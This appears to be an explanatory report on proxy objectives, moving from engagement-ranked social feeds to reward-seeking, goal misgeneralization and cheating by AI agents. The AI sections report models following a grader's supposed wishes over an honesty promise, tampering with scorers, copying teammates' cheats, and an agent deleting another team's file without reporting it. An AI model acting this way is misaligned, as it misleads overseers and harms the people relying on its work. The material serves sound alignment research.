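Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization, or dislike of the other party relative to one's own, by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between users' warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. Americans' average gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the narrowing is equivalent to reversing two and a half years of growth. Part of it came from users feeling cooler toward their own party.

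Reranking the feeds reduced time spent by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X. If X's own ranking had already maximized time spent, reranking could not have increased it.

Users' reported experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, and Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The most promising ranking was Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant drop in reported experience. Add News reduced polarization by 0.044. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the alternatives may have annoyed users partly because the team had little chance to test and refine them, which a platform would normally do.

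The evidence on polarization is modest. Only three of the ten main outcomes that Stray and colleagues chose in advance showed significant effects. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one false positive in about 40% of studies. The polarization result is more believable because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and two similar experiments by other researchers found reductions of 1 to 2 points. The experiment also didn't fully replace engagement ranking, because the extension started with the top 30 to 50 posts that each platform had chosen, then reordered, removed or added posts.

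The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a more controlled experiment that found a sharper contrast. Jason Burton and colleagues first had 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. They then asked 1,000 other people for their beliefs on those topics, showed them feeds of three posts, and asked again. The feeds used five rankings: random, total engagement, approval by the user's own political side, approval by both sides, and expected improvement in the accuracy of the group's beliefs.

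Ranking posts by approval from the user's own side, which the researchers treat as personalized engagement ranking, led to the least accurate and most polarized beliefs. But users rated those posts as more insightful and gave them more positive feedback. Ranking designed for accuracy produced more accurate beliefs than random or engagement ranking, and ranking that required approval from both sides increased agreement in some cases.

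A platform that judged these feeds by user ratings would have picked the one that misinformed people most. Whether engagement worked in this experiment depends on whether the true objective is for users to feel informed or to be informed. Participants saw only three posts per feed and answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long the differences would last in an ordinary feed.

### Small effects and missing effects

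Many experiments on feeds have found no effect on attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a test that reduced posts from politically similar sources, along with uncivil content and content from sources that often post misinformation. Polarization and belief in false claims did not measurably change. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a series of experiments altered YouTube recommendations. This affected which videos people watched and how much time they spent, but barely changed their political attitudes.

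Such results can mean that engagement ranking does little harm, but some outcomes are hard for any ranking to change. Neil Malhotra, who co-led the 2020 chronological experiment, said in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that attitudes are "very sticky", and people also get information from many other sources. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking usually shift broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. More specific experiences, such as unwanted contact from strangers, are easier to change.

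Detecting small effects requires large samples. If researchers asked each person a question once, they would need about 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 21,500 for the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found. Surveying the same people before and after reduces these numbers because it removes differences that existed from the start.

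Null results from larger studies are therefore more informative. If Facebook split its survey of 100,000 people evenly, it had a good chance of detecting an effect on well-being as small as 0.02 standard deviations. Finding none is fairly strong evidence that the ranking change did little for the well-being of the users who got it. A null result from a few thousand people can't rule out an effect of the size Stray and colleagues measured.

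The intervention may also change little of what users see. Political posts made up only 13.5% of Facebook feeds in the 2020 experiments, and posts from untrustworthy sources 2.6%, so even a large percentage change in either affected few of the posts people saw. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones.

### When creators respond

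Nearly all these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so the people writing posts had little reason to change them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people gradually learn from ranking what kind of post will spread, which changes what is available to everyone. Experiments on individual users' beliefs miss this effect. For example, the Polish party that turned to negative posts reached users with those posts regardless of how their feeds were ranked.

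*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models competition among creators as a game in which each creator chooses how much quality and how much clickbait to put into a post. Both raise engagement, but quality makes the post better for users and clickbait makes it worse. The platform shows each user the highest-scoring post that the user is willing to read. Creators want their posts to be shown, but both quality and clickbait take resources to produce. At equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing only their own strategy.

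A small version has two creators. An ordinary post has quality 0 and costs nothing. A good post has quality 5 and costs 0.3, where being shown to every user is worth 1. Clickbait is free, but creators add it only if it brings them more views. Engagement is quality plus clickbait, and the creators share users equally if their posts tie. There are two kinds of user:

- A tolerant user gets 1 + quality − clickbait from a post.
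- A strict user gets 1 + quality − 3 × clickbait.

Either kind refuses a post that would leave them below zero.

If the platform picks posts at random, quality brings no extra views. Both creators make ordinary posts without clickbait, and every user gets 1.

Now suppose the platform ranks by engagement and all users are tolerant. An ordinary post can reach an engagement of only 1 before users refuse it, so a good post always wins, and both creators pay for quality. They then add clickbait to outrank each other until they reach 6, the most users will accept. Each creator earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and each user gets 1 + 5 − 6 = 0. Engagement ranking has raised the quality of posts, but users are worse off than with random recommendations.

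If 60% of users are strict, the result reverses. Strict users refuse a good post with more than 2 units of clickbait. If both creators stop at 2, each again earns 0.2. A creator who went up to 6 would win all the tolerant users but lose all the strict ones, earning only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so both creators stop at 2.

| Ranking and audience | Posts at equilibrium | Strict user gets | Tolerant user gets | Average |
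| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, any audience | Ordinary, no clickbait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engagement, all tolerant | Good, 6 units of clickbait | – | 0 | 0 |
| Engagement, all strict | Good, 2 units of clickbait | 0 | – | 0 |
| Engagement, 60% strict | Good, 2 units of clickbait | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Quality, any audience | Good, no clickbait | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a mixed audience, engagement ranking beats random recommendations on average, but only the tolerant users benefit, because the strict users' limits protect them. The strict users would have been better off with random recommendations. The benefit also depends on how many strict users there are, because if they made up less than half of the audience, a creator could gain by abandoning them and adding more clickbait.

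Ranking by quality is best for everyone here, but Immorlica and colleagues note that platforms often can't observe quality. They also prove three results about the general model. Better posts tend to contain more clickbait, a pattern they also found in Milli and colleagues' Twitter data. Making clickbait harder to produce can lower the average quality that users see, because creators who need clickbait to compete have less effort left for quality. And once creators have adjusted, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

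The model assumes that users can judge a post before reading it and that the platform knows which posts they would refuse. Real clickbait works partly because people can't judge it in advance, so real users may be less protected than those in the model.

A ranking can also affect how audiences behave, and their behavior can then change the ranking. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which combining personalization with a reward for engagement increased polarization and consumption of ideologically extreme content.

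### When engagement tracks what users value

Some forms of engagement are better proxies than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and openness to change, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among these posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.15.

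The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against their values. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply to argue, so the algorithm may have learned to show them more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the posts the algorithm chose matched Republicans' values slightly and still went against Democrats' values.

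Engagement also seems to be a worse guide for the most popular posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis in which users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, "good for the world" less often and "bad for the world" more often than average. Errors at the top of a ranking matter most. Workshop participants found that quality and engagement conflicted more for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, but kept using these predictions elsewhere.

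Algorithmic feeds may serve heavy users better than others. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological to algorithmic feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. An algorithm has more data on people who use it often, which could make its choices better for them. Alternatively, people who dislike algorithmic feeds may use social media less.

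The agreement between engagement and what serves users can improve over a longer period. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than for users without the change. In a short test, the demotion would have looked like a loss of engagement. Facebook saw the reverse when it removed quality terms, as described earlier, with activity higher after a month but lower after two years.

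Platforms can also correct engagement ranking without replacing it. In 2022 Facebook added a prediction of whether a user would dislike a post, based on signals such as clicking the X to hide it. Users became 3.3% more likely to call posts worth their time, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. People give negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but the negative reactions contained information that likes and comments lacked.

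## Whether the agreement lasts when conditions change

Engineers can read their platform's ranking formula to see which kinds of engagement it rewards, but nobody can read a trained policy that way. Training selects for behavior that earns reward. A policy can earn reward by pursuing the true objective or something that merely accompanied it in training, and the two look the same until conditions change.

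### Two goals that coincide in training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers training that produces a model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. It calls such a model pseudo-aligned if this objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

This can happen when the model pursues something correlated with the training objective, or when a weakness in the model hides the difference between its objective and the training objective. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

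A related term, goal misgeneralization, means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The term applies whether or not the model contains an optimizer.

The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as fetching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

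This failure differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. The agent learned running right as a proxy during training. More practice on the same levels could not have corrected this, since both goals earned the full reward, but moving the coin in even a few percent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Suppose the coin moves in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs right collects half of the moved coins by accident. It then earns 99% of the available reward, while an agent that fetches the coin earns 100%. Because of that difference, training can reinforce fetching the coin over running right.

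### Models that track their grader

A language model can learn a proxy that is harder to detect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever process scores its output) and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker does honest work if it believes the grader rewards honest work, so it can behave exactly like a model that serves its developers. It may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

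To distinguish the two kinds of model, researchers need a case where the grader's preferences differ from the developers'. Describing such a conflict in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognize the test and answer accordingly. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on synthetic memos, articles and papers implying that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy saw about 9,200 documents, half about the grader's preference and half about the users'.

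If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader supposedly prefers, and *R*₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = log(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Log-odds keep the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare.

The method needed two opposed preferences because early trials with one had failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please.

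Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed little.

Coding style is harmless, so the experiments also included a task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the gap calculated from the percentages.

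| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that graders reward finishing did not make the late version less honest, since it had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. The opposite belief made it far more honest, even though the documents that taught it that belief described a leadership that preferred finishing. Someone who saw only the 9% result would think the model was trustworthy, but its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

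Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted an average of 86 points.

These results cover only a narrow set of tasks, mostly coding, and unfinished versions of o3. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favored one side. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one model family, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. The o3 result may depend on how much training a model gets or which tasks it trains on.

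### What varied training selects for

Moving the coin works because running to the right then fails in some levels. Adding new environments may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well in all of them.

More variety could even make reward-seeking more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how traits spread during training. For a trait that each output either has or lacks, the formula implies that

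change in *T* ∝ *T*(1 − *T*) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where *T* is the share of outputs that have it. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. If replies that mention the grader earn 0.6 on average and other replies earn 0.5, mentioning the grader becomes more common even if it contributed nothing. In simulations, traits that correlated with reward spread, and traits that no output displayed could not spread at all. The starting model therefore limits what training can select.

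Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 3, 2026) presents a framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example, suppose each of 1,000 training updates raises the logit of every habit that is useful in the current environment by 0.01. A habit that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as likely as the general habit of working out what the grader rewards, a lead of about 4.6 logits. If all the updates come from one environment, both habits gain 10 and the specialized one keeps its lead. If the updates come equally from 100 environments, each specialized habit gains only 0.1 while the general habit gains 10, so the general habit becomes the more likely one in every environment.

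This ignores that training can reinforce a habit only when the model displays it, which slows the growth of rare habits. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, found that reward-seeking could start rarer and still dominate if training was diverse enough. The boundary was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the required diversity grew roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

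Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking. If every grader were accurate, both strategies would earn the same reward, and varied environments could remove narrow habits like running right without favoring reward-seeking. When a grader makes exploitable mistakes, a model that tracks the grader earns more than one that tracks the user, so training in varied environments would favor reward-seeking.

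### How widely current agents differ

Gray Swan's December 2026 results show how differently current agents treat flawed tests of their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

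The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
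| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google DeepMind's own models differ by a factor of eight. Training capable agents therefore doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The cause of the differences can't be determined from these figures, because the models vary in size, training data and safety training.

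A low cheating rate in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and found that agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% did.

Seeing a cheat accepted affected agents beyond the original task. Given a new problem and no record of teammates' work, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time can therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

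### What harmless cases imply

Researchers can accept all these results and still disagree about future systems. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on pseudo-alignment and posts online as evhub, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

One argument for tolerating imperfect proxies is that the omitted-attributes model unrealistically lets an optimizer trade any valued thing for any other. Real agents choose actions, and each action affects many things at once. The things people value may therefore tend to rise and fall together among outcomes that are easy to reach, so that it takes skill to increase one at the expense of another. If so, for each level of skill, there is some amount of error a proxy can have and still be good enough.

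Both premises are empirical, and they hold in some cases but not others. Sepsis patients who were treated faster were more likely to survive, but a hospital can improve its waiting-time figures by neglecting the sickest patients. To apply to future systems, the argument must also assume that proxies will improve at least as fast as the margin shrinks.

That premise is a forecast, and critics can reply that more capable agents will separate things that used to go together. Supporters can answer that the same progress should help AI systems learn what people want. But the o3 experiment shows that knowing what people want isn't enough, since the model often acted on the grader's supposed preference even when it had also learned what the leadership wanted.

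A second argument holds that some proxies for good behavior are worth training on, even if this makes them less useful as tests. If a developer keeps only models that pass a test, Bayes' rule gives

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned)/P(pass | misaligned).

Suppose that 20% of training runs produce an aligned model, and that the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 69% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs about four runs to get one. Now suppose the developer trains on the test, so that every model passes and the result no longer helps identify aligned models. Training on the test was the better choice if 80% of the models are now aligned, but if only 60% are, the developer should have kept the test separate.

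The argument therefore depends on how much the training improves the models and how much it weakens the test. There is some evidence of improvement. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes work in which OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and scores rose on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including gains in areas outside the training and greater resistance to prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. The gains were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

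The best reply is that a reward-seeker would improve on those benchmarks too. Higher scores show better behavior under testing, but they are weaker evidence that a larger share of models is aligned. Repeating the evaluation after changing what the model believes about its grader would help distinguish alignment from reward-seeking.

Marklund and colleagues argue that outcomes have been harmless because the optimizers were weak. They accept that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between that of their clumsy robot, which acts at random, and that of a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal.

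In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it probably won't even get a change to the code accepted. Serious damage requires competence. Their argument has four main premises:

- The agent understands its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest proxy score. This is an empirical claim about future systems. Critics can reply that real training stops far short of the maximum, though that gap may narrow as systems improve.
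- The agent pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. This is partly a design choice. Developers can revise rewards, or judge actions directly, for instance by training a system to imitate people.
- Capable pursuit of an arbitrary objective leaves the world much worse than ignorant action does. This is an empirical claim about which outcomes people value. It is plausible when an agent can rearrange the world, but much less so when it can only choose among films.
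- The designer can't supply enough information to make the proxy safe. This depends on how little the value of one outcome reveals about others, which is an empirical question. The reply is that human values have a lot of structure, which a model may already have learned from human writing.

The second premise is probably the most disputed, because developers do monitor and retrain their systems. But retraining helps only if someone notices the problem, and developers are unlikely to notice it in a model that behaves well whenever its inputs suggest it will be graded. Judging actions directly also limits what developers can train an agent to do. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for doing it, but can't show the agent which actions to imitate. Developers therefore have a reason to keep basing objectives on outcomes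 in the most valuable uses of AI.

Critics can also object that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that maximizes it, as happened in CoinRun. This weakens the link between a flawed reward and a catastrophe, but it doesn't make the agent safe. If the agent has learned some other fixed goal about outcomes and is capable enough, the same argument applies to that goal.

Both sides can agree that a limited agent with a decent proxy may be useful, which Marklund and colleagues themselves prove under certain conditions. The two sides disagree about whether the agent's limits will last. A record of harmless cases can't settle that question if the options and the optimizer stayed much the same.

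### Testing a proxy that seems to work

A designer can change those conditions before they change on their own. The first step is to choose an outcome that matters and keep it out of both training and model selection. Once a team starts picking versions by this outcome, it becomes another proxy and the team needs a new check. The random-reward control can still help show whether the proxy contributed anything, but it doesn't show whether the benefit will last.

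Suppose a podcast app has 400 editor-approved shows. For each recommendation, it draws 20 shows at random and picks the one with the highest predicted listening time. Listening time is the proxy, and the true objective is to recommend shows that people are glad they heard. A week later, the app asks a random sample of users whether the recommendation was worth their time, and it never trains on the answers. As a baseline, some users get random picks from the same 400 shows.

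The team then changes the conditions, with these invented results:

| Conditions | Minutes heard per recommendation | Worth it, ranked picks | Worth it, random picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: best of 20 approved shows | 24 | 62% | 50% |
| More pressure: best of all 400 approved shows | 27 | 64% | 50% |
| New options: best of 20, after adding 4,000 unapproved shows | 26 | 55% | 45% |
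| New options and more pressure: best of all 4,400 shows | 35 | 38% | 45% |
| New environment: best of 20 approved shows, at bedtime | 41 | 46% | 50% |

When the team optimized harder for minutes watched among the approved shows, both minutes and satisfaction rose, so the proxy has no serious error at the top of that catalog. If satisfaction had fallen as minutes rose, the team would have found overoptimization and could have stopped near the point where satisfaction peaked.

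Adding new shows did only modest harm while the app chose from 20 at a time. Ranked picks still beat random ones by 10 points, and at least half of the 7-point fall in satisfaction came from the larger catalog's lower average quality. But when the app could choose from every show, satisfaction fell below the random baseline while minutes rose. Some of the new shows evidently hold people's attention without being worth their time. The editors had been protecting users from the proxy's errors. Testing either change alone would not have shown how much, so the team should test changes together as well as separately.

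At bedtime, the shows and the ranking were the same as in the original condition, but people fell asleep with the app playing. Minutes rose while satisfaction fell below the baseline, so listening time had become a bad proxy. If minutes had fallen too, the team would have suspected the ranking model instead. The model might have learned to favor morning news because most of its training data came from commuters, which would be closer to what happened in CoinRun. The team could check whether the model kept confidently recommending the news at night or had simply become bad at predicting anything.

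As in the feed experiments, the survey also has to be large enough to detect the harm the team cares about. The team would need about 4,100 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 63% to 60%.

A podcast ranker can't tell that a survey is a test, but a language-model agent might. Changes to such an agent's environment should include changing what it believes the grader will reward and letting it see teammates cheat. If it still behaves well in both cases, that is better evidence of good intentions than another high score on a familiar benchmark, but only for the situations the team tried.

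Based on these results, the podcast team can keep using listening time to rank the approved catalog during the day, but it should use another measure at bedtime. It should not add unapproved shows to the catalog until it has a proxy that ranks them better.
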